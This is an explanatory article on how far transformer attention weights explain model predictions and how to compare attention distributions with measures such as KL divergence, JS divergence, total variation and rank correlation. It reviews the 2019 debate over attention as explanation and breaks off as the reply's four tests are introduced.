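# Attention patterns as explanations of transformer behaviour: how reliable they are and how easily they shift

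## What an attention pattern is and what it would mean for it to explain behaviour

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and updates a vector for each one, layer by layer. A language model uses the final vector at each position to assign a probability to every token that could come next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes it as the standard architecture for large language models. In its central operation, attention, the network takes a weighted average at each token of information from the tokens around it, with weights that sum to 1.

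Anyone with access to a model's internals can print these weights, which makes them an appealing explanation of its behaviour. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention could have the side benefit of making models more interpretable. If a model rates a film review as negative and most of the weight is on the word "waste", whether this shows that "waste" is the reason for the rating depends on what the weights do inside the network and on what one wants from an explanation.

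### How one head works

A transformer keeps a vector at each token position, called the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's embedding (a learned vector for that token), and every layer adds its output to it. An attention head carries information from the residual stream at some positions to the residual stream at another. It multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head uses the queries and keys only to determine which positions it reads from, and the values are what it reads there.

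To update one position, the head takes that position's query and computes its dot product with the key of every position it may read from. It divides each result by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The number that comes out is the attention score $s_j$ for token $j$. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, and the head averages the value vectors $v_j$ with those weights:

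$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad r = \sum_j w_j v_j$$

A final learned matrix maps $r$ back to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is meant to help training. Dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients, the signals a network learns from, almost vanish.

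Models that generate text from left to right use a causal mask, which sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity so that their weights are exactly zero. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, with weight 1, while the hundredth divides its weight among a hundred positions.

Take the text "dull slow film" and the row of weights for "film", the last token. Suppose queries and keys have four entries and the dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives scores of 2, 1 and 0.

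| Token read from | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (1, 0) | (0.665, 0) |
| slow | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.245) |
| film | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (3, 3) | (0.270, 0.270) |
| Sum | | 11.107 | 1.000 | | (0.935, 0.515) |

Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would have given the same weights, because only the differences between scores matter. A weight of 0.665 is a share of the total, so it shows that "dull" matched the query better than the other two did, but not how well it matched in absolute terms.

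A layer runs many heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and a model stacks many layers. LLaMA-3.2-3B, one of the small models examined in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026), has 28 layers of 24 heads, so it produces 672 separate attention patterns for a single text. The feed-forward layers between the attention layers process each position on its own (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026), so one token can affect what the model computes at another, including any later prediction, only through the heads. This is the best reason to take attention weights seriously.

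### What a heat map shows and what it leaves out

The attention pattern is the full table of weights for one head on one input, with a row for every query token. A heat map colours each cell by its weight, or colours the words of the text by their weights in a single row. In the example above, "dull" would be dark, "slow" pale and "film" nearly white.

An attention pattern leaves out the value vectors. In the table, "film" receives about a third of the weight of "slow" but contributes more to the output (0.382 against 0.245 when weight is multiplied by value vector length), because its value vector is over four times as long. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that where a head reads from is separate from what it copies, and that different matrices control the two. For this reason, some of their diagrams multiply each weight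 by the length of the value vector at that position. This helps, but it still leaves out the vector's direction, which determines which next tokens become more likely.

The heat map also labels each position only with its word, although beyond the first layer the residual stream there also holds whatever earlier heads wrote. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a", with a weight of 0.87. From the words alone this looks like noise, but the researchers traced it to an earlier head, which had read the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambia-related information at the position of the "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight dropped to 0.08. The later head seems to have been detecting a mismatch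 between countries, with the information about one of them stored at the "a".

### Three claims under one sentence

People who say that attention explains an output can mean quite different things by it.

The most modest is a reading claim: the weights describe where a head read from. This is true almost by construction, because the weights are the coefficients in the head's average. The main caveat, as in the Zambia case, is that a head reads from positions, and a position may also hold information from other words. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) defends attention as a form of partial transparency in roughly this sense, as a part of the model that people can look at and understand.

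A removal claim goes further and holds that the weights predict what would happen if a token were absent, so deleting a token should change the output a lot if its weight is high and little if its weight is low. Most users want this kind of claim. *RIFT* (2026) opens with the question of which context tokens an answer depended on, and checks candidate measures by replacing a token with a random one and recording the effect. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead approximates removal by leaving the text unchanged, setting the weights on the part to be removed to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to 1. In the worked row, removing "dull" this way leaves weights of 0.731 and 0.269 on the other two tokens and moves the head's output from (0.935, 0.515) to (0.807, 1.538).

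The reweighting claim is that, with the text unchanged, different weights would have produced different behaviour. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, use a negative film review to show how this claim can fail. The original weights favoured "waste". They constructed an alternative set that favoured "was", and the model's output was 0.01 with either set, which is strongly negative. Their model was a recurrent network, an older design, with a single attention layer on top. The arithmetic of the toy example helps explain this result. If "dull" and "slow" had shared one value vector, any amount of weight could have moved between them without changing the head's output.

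None of these claims guarantees the next. A head may read heavily from a word whose content also appears elsewhere in the text, so that deleting the word doesn't change the output. A word may strongly affect the output through one head while the heat map shows another. The usual mistake is to establish the reading claim, which is easy, and then to talk as if that also established the removal claim.

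Wiegreffe and Pinter raise a reasonable objection to testing the reweighting claim by hand. The network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with all the others, so an experimenter who overwrites the weights is studying a combination that the trained model might never produce. They add that attention can offer one explanation without being the only one. Both points seem right, but they bear more on how to run the test than on whether to run it, because someone who says "the output is negative because the model attended to 'waste'" is also making a claim about what would have happened if it had attended differently.

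### Faithful, plausible, and how ablation tells them apart

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what actually drove the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can be the worst outcome. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of why the model predicted it. They also imagine a system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would perform better with this system because they would learn to be suspicious when punctuation was highlighted, even though every map would be a false description of the model. An explanation therefore can't be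 shown to be faithful by people approving of it or performing better with it.

Attention maps are at particular risk here, because readers expect to see weight on "waste" in a bad review. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that if one only wants a plausible rationale, a second, equally good attention pattern is no objection to the first. It is a serious objection for anyone auditing a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts these definitions, along with a view from the philosophy of science that a causal explanation consists of claims about what would happen if someone altered the thing that does the explaining. By that standard, the reading claim describes the model's workings, and only the removal and reweighting claims could explain its behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg also urge researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any summary of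 a large network leaves something out and a determined critic will always find a counterexample.

Researchers test such claims with a standard method called ablation, in which they remove or blank some part, run the model again and measure how the output changes. When the part is a token, they commonly report two measures. Comprehensiveness is the change after removing the tokens that the explanation ranks highest, and sufficiency is the change after removing the ones it ranks lowest. A faithful ranking should give a large value for comprehensiveness and a small one for sufficiency. *Contribution Weights* (2026) scores raw attention and alternative methods on both.

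The part can also be a whole head. Kadem and Zheng (2026) write in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that a picture of attention shows what the model attended to, whereas ablation shows what would happen without a given head. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a dataset, which is less likely to put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.

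Either way, removing a head also shifts the attention patterns of later heads, because they compute their queries and keys from the changed residual stream. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a way to prevent this by recording all attention weights in a normal run, then running the model again without the head while forcing the recorded weights on all the others. Results in that paper were similar with and without the forced weights. Ablation can still make important heads look unimportant, because if two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little.

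### Small changes of input

Suppose a reviewer saves a heat map to document why a model rejected an application, then corrects a typo in the text and runs the model again. The decision is the same, but the map now highlights a different word, so it is unclear which map explains the decision. This doubt rests on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify behind many tests of explanations: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. The assumption is open to doubt, since a network might reach the same answer through different reasoning, in which case the change in the map would be accurate.

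What counts as a small change is harder to settle for text than for images, where one can nudge every pixel slightly. Four kinds of change are useful to distinguish:

- A typo changes a character or two. It can also change the number of tokens: Elhage and colleagues mention that "Ralph" is one token when a space precedes it and two ("R" and "alph") when the space is missing. The attention pattern then gains a row and a column.
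- A synonym replaces one word with another of nearly the same meaning, and often leaves the other tokens in place.
- A paraphrase keeps the meaning but may change most of the words and their order, so there is no obvious way to match the old weights with the new ones.
- Noise is a small random vector added to the token embeddings. An experimenter can make it as weak as desired and the tokens stay aligned, but the result corresponds to no text that anyone could type.

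These changes are small in different senses, whether measured by spelling, meaning, or distance between vectors. A change can be small by one measure and large by another. Swapping "Ivory Coast" for "Zambia" alters little of the text but changes what the passage says, so a head that compares countries should respond to it. The fall from 0.87 to 0.08 therefore isn't a sign of instability.

A shift in attention is hard to interpret without knowing whether the output also changed. If the weights change and the output doesn't, either those weights had little effect on the output or the model could reach the same answer another way. In both cases, the attention pattern for one version of the text is a poor guide to the next. Whether the output counts as changed depends on how it is measured, because a predicted label can stay the same while its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55. If the weights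 and the output both change, the shift in attention may have caused the change in output, but the edit may also have altered each separately, for instance by changing the value vectors as well as the keys. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter can run the model on the edited text while holding the attention weights at their old values. If the output still changes, the shift in attention wasn't needed to produce that change.

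## How two attention distributions are compared

Testing whether a typo shifted a model's attention, or whether two models attend alike, requires measuring the difference between two rows of attention weights. The weights in a row sum to 1, so each row is a probability distribution over tokens, and researchers have taken most of their measures from statistics and information theory. The choice of measure matters because two rows can be almost identical by one common measure and close to opposite by another.

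Below, $P$ and $Q$ are two rows over the same $n$ tokens, with weights $p_i$ and $q_i$.

### The usual measures

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i \lvert p_i-q_i\rvert$$

Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of the attention weight that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the value vectors are held fixed, the head's output changes by at most the total variation times the largest distance between any two value vectors. However, total variation doesn't reflect how large a change is relative to a token's original weight. A token that drops from 0.80 to 0.73 adds as much to it as one that drops from 0.08 to 0.01, although the second loses seven-eighths of its weight.

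KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) works with proportions instead:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

KL divergence is 0 for identical rows and has no upper limit. Each log ratio is weighted by $p_i$, so KL grows quickly when $Q$ gives very little weight to a token that has a lot of weight in $P$. It is much less sensitive to how $Q$ spreads weight over tokens that have little or no weight in $P$. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the result.

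JS divergence (Jensen–Shannon) removes that asymmetry by comparing each row with the midpoint $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,M)$$

The maximum JS divergence is $\ln 2$, about 0.693, and Jain and Wallace point out that this holds for rows of any length. Two rows reach this maximum when they have no attended token in common. The divergence is then the same whether a head moved all its weight to the next word or to the other end of the text.

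Cosine similarity treats the rows as vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(P,Q)=\frac{\sum_i p_iq_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}}$$

The cosine similarity of two attention distributions lies between 0 and 1 because no weight is negative. The calculation multiplies and squares the weights, so the largest ones affect the result far more than the rest. Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each row's mean, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

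Rank correlations discard the weights and keep only their order. If $d_i$ is the difference between a token's rank in $P$ and its rank in $Q$, and $C$ and $D$ are the numbers of token pairs that the two rows put in the same and in opposite order, then without ties

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},\qquad \tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau compare only the order of the weights. Both equal 1 when the order is the same and −1 when it is completely reversed. In the earlier row for "dull slow film", the weights were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the head had not divided its dot products by 2, the weights would have been 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. About a fifth of the total weight would have moved, but both correlations between the two rows would be exactly 1 because the order is the same.

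Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ most-attended tokens that the two rows have in common, from 0 to 1. It ignores the order within the top $k$ and everything below it.

### One pair of rows, measured every way

Suppose a head attends to six tokens, and an edit changes its attention row from $P=(0.80, 0.08, 0.05, 0.04, 0.02, 0.01)$ to $Q=(0.80, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08)$. The first token keeps its weight, and the other five weights appear in reverse order.

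The absolute differences sum to 0.20, so total variation is 0.10. KL is $0.07\ln 8+0.03\ln 2.5$, and it is the same in both directions only because the second distribution has the five smaller weights in reverse order. For Spearman, the squared rank differences sum to 40, which gives $1-240/210$. For Kendall, the five pairs that include the first token have the same order in both distributions, and the other ten have opposite orders.

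The last column of the table leaves out the first token and divides the remaining weights by 0.20 so that they sum to 1 again. The rows become (0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05) and its reverse.

| Measure | Range | All six tokens | First token dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence | 0 upwards | 0.173 | 0.865 |
| JS divergence | 0 to 0.693 | 0.038 | 0.188 |
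| Cosine similarity | 0 to 1 | 0.991 | 0.473 |
| Pearson correlation | −1 to 1 | 0.988 | −0.933 |
| Spearman's rho | −1 to 1 | −0.14 | −1 |
| Kendall's tau | −1 to 1 | −0.33 | −1 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The edit would seem to change almost nothing in a paper that reported only the cosine of the full rows, but would look like a total reversal if the paper reported only Spearman's rho without the first token.

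The example resembles real attention because language models often put most of a row's weight on the first token, regardless of its meaning (a later section explains why). Such a token is called an attention sink. In *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) found that the sink received 68% of the weight on average in GPT-2 and 84% in Llama-3.2-1B. They also proved that if two rows give the sink the same weight $s$, the JS divergence between the full rows is $1-s$ times the divergence between the remaining weights rescaled to sum to 1. This is why JS divergence falls from 0.188 to 0.038 in the table. Total variation and KL divergence shrink by the same factor of five.

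The sink also narrows the range of possible values. Two rows that each place at least 0.80 of their attention on it always have a cosine above 0.94 and a JS divergence below 0.14. A cosine of 0.95 is therefore near the minimum, even though it sounds like close agreement.

Dropping the sink (the first token) can reverse a comparison. Papamichalis and Ruane give the example of three heads with rows A = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), B = (0.70, 0.24, 0.06) and C = (0.90, 0.02, 0.08). By JS divergence on the full rows, C is closer to A (0.019) than B is (0.032). Without the first token, B is identical to A, because both split the remaining attention four to one, while C splits it one to four. They then drew 50,000 such triples of heads from each of ten pretrained models and tested which of two heads was closer to a third. Dropping the sink changed the answer in 17% to 47% of cases, depending on the model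 and the measure, compared with the 50% expected if both answers were random.

Keeping the sink and dropping it are both valid conventions, since the share of attention that goes to the sink is a real property of a head, but neither is a safe default. In one test, Papamichalis and Ruane deleted the 20% of heads that looked most redundant and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. Llama-3.2-1B's perplexity rose from 15 to about 2,094 when they picked the heads by JS divergence on full rows, and to about 71 when they dropped the sink first. For GPT-2, full rows gave the lower perplexity (75 against 106). It seems best to report the sink's weight separately, compare the rest of the distribution on its own, and state that this was done.

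Papamichalis and Ruane favour another measure, the Aitchison distance. It takes the logarithm of every weight, subtracts the row's mean logarithm, and computes the straight-line distance between the results. Its square splits exactly into a part for the sink and a part for everything else. For the six-token rows, the distance is 3.21 with or without the first token. Using logarithms lets a token with a millionth of the weight count as much as one that matters to the output. The researchers accept that such tokens have no real effect on it, but found that weights below one in a million contributed at most 4.6% of the squared distance between heads.

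### How much weight a small JS divergence allows to move

JS divergence and total variation constrain each other:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}^2\;\le\;\mathrm{JS}\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}\cdot\ln 2$$

The left side follows from Pinsker's inequality, under which KL is at least twice the square of total variation. The total variation between each row and the midpoint is half that between the two rows, so each of the two KL terms in the JS formula is at least $\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}^2$. For the six-token rows, the three quantities are 0.005, 0.038 and 0.069.

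Because of the square, a JS divergence that looks negligible can go with a sizeable movement of weight. In *DRAMA*, Hung, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that writes an answer by refining all of it over many steps. They computed the JS divergence between each head's row at one step and the same row at the next, and converted it into a redundancy score, $1 - \mathrm{JS}/\ln 2$. The score stayed above 0.99 for most of the process. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a JS divergence of 0.0069, and by the inequality, up to 12% of the weight could be moving at every step. The true movement may well have been much smaller, but the score alone doesn't establish that.

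To compare JS divergence figures across papers, a reader also needs to know the logarithm base and whether a square root was taken. With base-2 logarithms, the maximum is 1 and the six-token value is 0.054, compared with 0.038 for natural logarithms. Some software returns the square root, which would be 0.19 for the natural-log value. *DeferKV* (2026) and *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) both use base 2, and the second specifies that it takes no square root.

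### Zeros, ties and tiny weights

If $Q$ gives exactly zero to a token that has any weight in $P$, then $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q)$ is infinite. This is routine with sparse attention, a way of saving computation in which each query reads from only a few tokens. Fan and Tan (2026), in *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention*, choose JS divergence for this reason. They show that when a method discards a share $\alpha$ of the weight and rescales the rest, the JS divergence depends on $\alpha$ alone:

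$$\mathrm{JS}=\ln 2+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\ln(1-\alpha)-\frac{2-\alpha}{2}\ln(2-\alpha)$$

Keeping only the top three tokens of the six-token row $P$ discards 0.07 of the weight. The JS divergence is then 0.025, and total variation is 0.07. KL from the full row to the shortened one is infinite, while KL in the other direction is $-\ln 0.93$, or 0.073, because every token in the shortened row also has weight in the full one. KL from the original to the approximation therefore heavily penalises tokens that the approximation missed, while the reverse mostly penalises weight that the approximation puts on tokens with almost none in the original.

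The common remedy is to replace zeros with a tiny number, but the result then depends partly on that number. In this example, KL from the full row is 0.65 if the zeros become one millionth and 1.29 if they become one ten-billionth. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) mentions only "a small $\epsilon$ value". Papamichalis and Ruane repeat their measurements with three values, which is the better practice.

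Rank correlations have the opposite weakness, since a token with almost no weight counts as much as any other. In a row of 1,000 tokens where five hold nearly all the weight, about 99% of pairs consist of two tokens from the other 995. If two such rows agree perfectly on the five but order the rest at random, Kendall's tau will be around 0.01. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) criticises Jain and Wallace's use of Kendall's tau on these grounds, and uses Pearson correlation and JS divergence instead.

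Jain and Wallace had acknowledged the problem. They had used tau to compare attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, one based on gradients and one on deleting the word. They replied that noise should have lowered the correlation between those two measures just as much, but it did not. This is a fair point but perhaps not decisive, because both measures track changes in the same output and so might agree even about unimportant words. Jain and Wallace also considered comparing only the top $k$ tokens, but saw no clear way to choose $k$ or to correlate two sets with different members.

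Exact ties usually come from the causal mask, which gives masked tokens zero weight in both rows. Including these tokens inflates the correlation. Adding six masked positions to the six-token rows raises Spearman's rho from −0.14 to 0.84, with tied tokens sharing their average rank. It is safer to compute the correlation only over tokens that the query could attend to. A top-$k$ overlap needs a stated rule for ties at the boundary; *How LLMs Are Persuaded* breaks them by position in the text.

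### Longer texts, many heads and tokens that no longer line up

Several of these measures grow with the length of the text even if the head behaves the same way. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* measures how concentrated a row is by its KL divergence from a uniform distribution over the same tokens. This equals $\ln n$ minus the row's entropy, $H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, so its maximum is 4.6 for 100 tokens and 6.9 for 1,000. JS divergence has a fixed maximum, but its typical values can still rise towards it. When Fan and Tan restricted GPT-2's rows to a window of tokens, the divergence from the full rows rose from 0.291 to 0.345 as texts got longer.

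*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) divides entropy by $\ln n$ to correct for length. This makes the maximum 1 at every length, but a head that spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens will score 0.50 on a text of 100 tokens and 0.33 on one of 1,000, which wrongly suggests that it has become more focused. The same paper also tries computing entropy over only the $k$ largest weights, or only the first 256 positions. Comparing texts of equal length is simpler where possible.

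A model has hundreds of heads, and whether one averages them before or after comparing can determine the result. Suppose that on one text, one head attends only to token 1 and another only to token 2, and that on an edited text the two heads swap tokens. Comparing head by head gives the maximum JS divergence for both. Averaging the heads first gives (0.5, 0.5) on both texts and a divergence of zero. In general, averaging first can lower KL, JS and total variation but never raise them. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) averages heads first, whereas Hung and colleagues compare the same head and query each time and average afterwards, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

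The kind of average also matters. Papamichalis and Ruane summarise a head over many rows with a geometric mean, which suits their distance measure but inflates the share of a token present in every row. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the attention sink's share was 0.08 in the average row but 0.43 in the summary. When they repeated the head comparisons with ordinary means, the conclusions still reversed in 18% to 45% of cases.

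Every formula above also assumes that position $i$ holds the same token in both rows. Suppose an edit inserts a word after the first token, and the head ignores it and gives every other token the same weight as before. The row $P$ becomes (0.80, 0, 0.08, 0.05, 0.04, 0.02, 0.01). Comparing this with the old row position by position gives a total variation of 0.08, nearly as much as the complete reversal in the example, and an infinite KL divergence. Both measures are zero if the tokens are matched first.

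When a typo changes how a word is split into tokens, the two distributions can usually still be compared word by word, by adding up the weights of each word's pieces. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* works with tables of words rather than tokens. With paraphrases, the words themselves often can't be matched, so only summaries such as entropy or how far back a head tends to attend can be compared. These summaries can't show whether the head still attends to the same content.

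### Why studies of compressed attention report several numbers

While a language model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in what is called the KV cache. The cache becomes very large for long texts, so engineers compress it and check how much the attention weights have changed. This is an unusually well-controlled setting for comparing measures of that change, because the text and the model stay the same and the tokens line up.

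*LOOKAT* (Karmore, 2026) compresses each key by replacing it with a few references to a table of typical key fragments. The paper reports the KL divergence from the original row to the compressed one for each head and query, Spearman's rho between the weights, the overlap of the five most-attended tokens, and the cosine similarity of the resulting outputs. The first two measures can diverge widely. Mean KL was 1.04 for texts of 64 tokens and 8.29 for texts of 1,024, while Spearman's rho fell only from 0.989 to 0.928. Karmore argues that attention only needs the ranking of the scores to be preserved. This claim is too strong, because the "dull slow film" row kept its ranking while a fifth of the weight moved. Karmore's formula for Spearman's rho also covers whole tables of weights. If these included the masked half, the correlation would be too high, for the reason given above.

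Teng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SlimKV*, condense stretches of text into summary tokens and test what happens when they remove the information about position from the keys. They average the attention patterns, exclude masked cells, and compare the results in four ways:

- the Pearson correlation between all the cells of the two patterns
- the same correlation after averaging the cells within coarse blocks
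- the JS divergence between distance profiles, which add up the weight by how far back the attended token lies
- the JS divergence between column profiles, which add up the weight by the position of the attended token

One profile can change while the other stays the same. If the third token attends to the first and the fourth to the second, and they then swap targets, only the distance profile changes. If instead the third token attends to the first and the fourth to the third, and both then switch to the second, only the column profile changes. Both profiles pool many rows, so their divergences tend to be small. When Teng and colleagues removed position information from ordinary tokens, the cell-by-cell correlation dropped to 0.757, yet the distance profiles differed by only 0.006.

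Of these measures, only Karmore's output cosine takes the value vectors into account, so some studies use additional measures. *Quantized Keys Steal Attention* (2026), on video generation, reports how much weight shifted to the compressed tokens as a group, the JS divergence of the weights, and the squared error of the outputs. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* adds regret, the original weight lost by choosing the approximation's highest-weighted token instead of the original's. In the six-token example, regret is zero because both rows give the first token the most weight. Without that token, it is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. *AnchorKV* (2026) compares outputs by cosine and plots every combination of layer, head and text, because a good average can hide large errors in a minority of heads. On one retrieval test, 0.2% of cases fell below a cosine of 0.9 with its own method, compared with 8.4% for the best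 method that deletes tokens.

The choice of measure can also change which model ranks best. In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) asked several models to predict where people would look in 33 pictures, and compared the predictions with the recorded gaze of ten people. The predictions were heat maps that the models produced on request, not attention weights, but some of the measures are also used to compare attention. Gemini Pro came closest to the human maps on three of the four measures, and GPT-4o came closest on the fourth, KL divergence.

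Even using several measures together doesn't determine what counts as a large difference. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* uses a sensible baseline, the JS divergence between the attention of two models with the same structure, size and training data but slightly different training methods. It calls other differences large or small relative to that baseline.

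## Whether a different attention pattern can give the same prediction

If replacing a model's attention pattern with a very different one gives the same prediction, it is hard to see how the original pattern could be the reason for it. Researchers argued over this in 2019, mostly with experiments on recurrent text classifiers that had a single attention layer. Few people still build such models, but authors still cite the dispute to defend or criticise attention maps, and the argument about what a second pattern proves applies to any network.

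In these classifiers, an encoder produced a vector for each word, called its hidden state. The encoder was usually a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text once forwards and once backwards. It carries information along as it reads, so a word's hidden state can contain information from every other word. The attention layer took a weighted average of the hidden states, and a final layer turned this average into a prediction. Each text therefore had a single row of attention weights, and the final layer's only input was the average computed with them. Attention weights should be at least as likely to explain predictions in these classifiers as in any other model.

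### Weak correlations and alternative patterns

Jain and Wallace trained such models on seven text classification datasets, four sets of reading questions, and SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The classification data included film reviews, news topics, tweets about drug reactions, and hospital discharge summaries labelled for diabetes or for the type of anaemia.

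They first compared the attention weights with the gradient and with the effect of deleting a word. This gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. The table gives the average Kendall's tau for some of the datasets, with a range where the classes differed.

| Dataset | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and deletion, LSTM | Attention and gradient, no recurrence |
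|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDb (whole film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN (questions on news articles) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

The last column comes from a simpler model in which each word's vector depends on that word alone. Its attention agreed much better with the gradient, which suggests that the LSTM's mixing of words before the attention layer caused much of the disagreement. The closer agreement between gradient and deletion, mentioned earlier, held on every dataset except SNLI. Wiegreffe and Pinter disputed much of the rest of the paper but found this part convincing.

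Jain and Wallace then tested the reweighting claim. They kept the hidden states fixed, randomly shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text, and recorded the median change in the output. For the film review with "waste", the median change was 0.006. It was also tiny for many other texts, including some where a single word had held most of the weight.

They also searched for the attention pattern that differed most from the original while preserving the prediction. An optimiser maximised the JS divergence between the new and original weights while keeping the total variation between the old and new outputs within 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. On many texts, the divergence came close to its maximum of 0.69, which means the two patterns had almost no attended words in common. This was only slightly harder to achieve when the original weights had a strong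 peak. The main exception was the summaries of patients whom the model classified as diabetic. A few words in these summaries almost determine the classification, and moving attention away from them did change the output.

The shuffling is stronger evidence than the search, because a random shuffle isn't chosen to preserve the prediction. An IMDb film review has 179 words on average, so the optimiser can adjust 179 weights to keep a single output unchanged, and it would be surprising if it failed.

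### Zeroing weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently tested something closer to the removal claim. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. This removes a word's hidden state but leaves the word in the text, where it has already influenced its neighbours. They regarded this test as the lowest standard attention could be expected to meet. They used questions sorted into ten topics and reviews with five or ten possible ratings.

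Their main models applied attention twice, first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, and the tests concerned the sentence weights. Removing the top-weighted sentence nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. In 8% to 12%, removing the top sentence changed the decision and removing the random one did not. The reverse happened in roughly 1% to 3%. The decision rarely changed partly because documents are repetitive. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, and any one of them is enough to classify it.

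To allow for such repetition, Serrano and Smith kept removing items, from the highest weight down, until the decision changed. If the weights rank importance correctly, no other order should change the decision with fewer removals. They compared this order with a random one and with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. The attention order usually beat the random one. However, for every model with an encoder, the documents on which the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order outnumbered those on which it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. The gradient has an advantage because it depends on what each hidden state contains, whereas the weight is only that state's share of the weighted average.

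In several models that applied attention directly to hundreds of words, nearly all the words in the median document had to be removed before the decision changed. An explanation that needs hundreds of words is little use to a reader, even if the ranking is right. Decisions changed after fewer removals when the encoder could mix only neighbouring words, and after far fewer when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked words about as well as the gradient, or better. This fits the last column of Jain and Wallace's results.

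### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to hand-made attention weights in general, and also to the way Jain and Wallace had built a new set for each text. They proposed four tests and ran them on LSTM classifiers.

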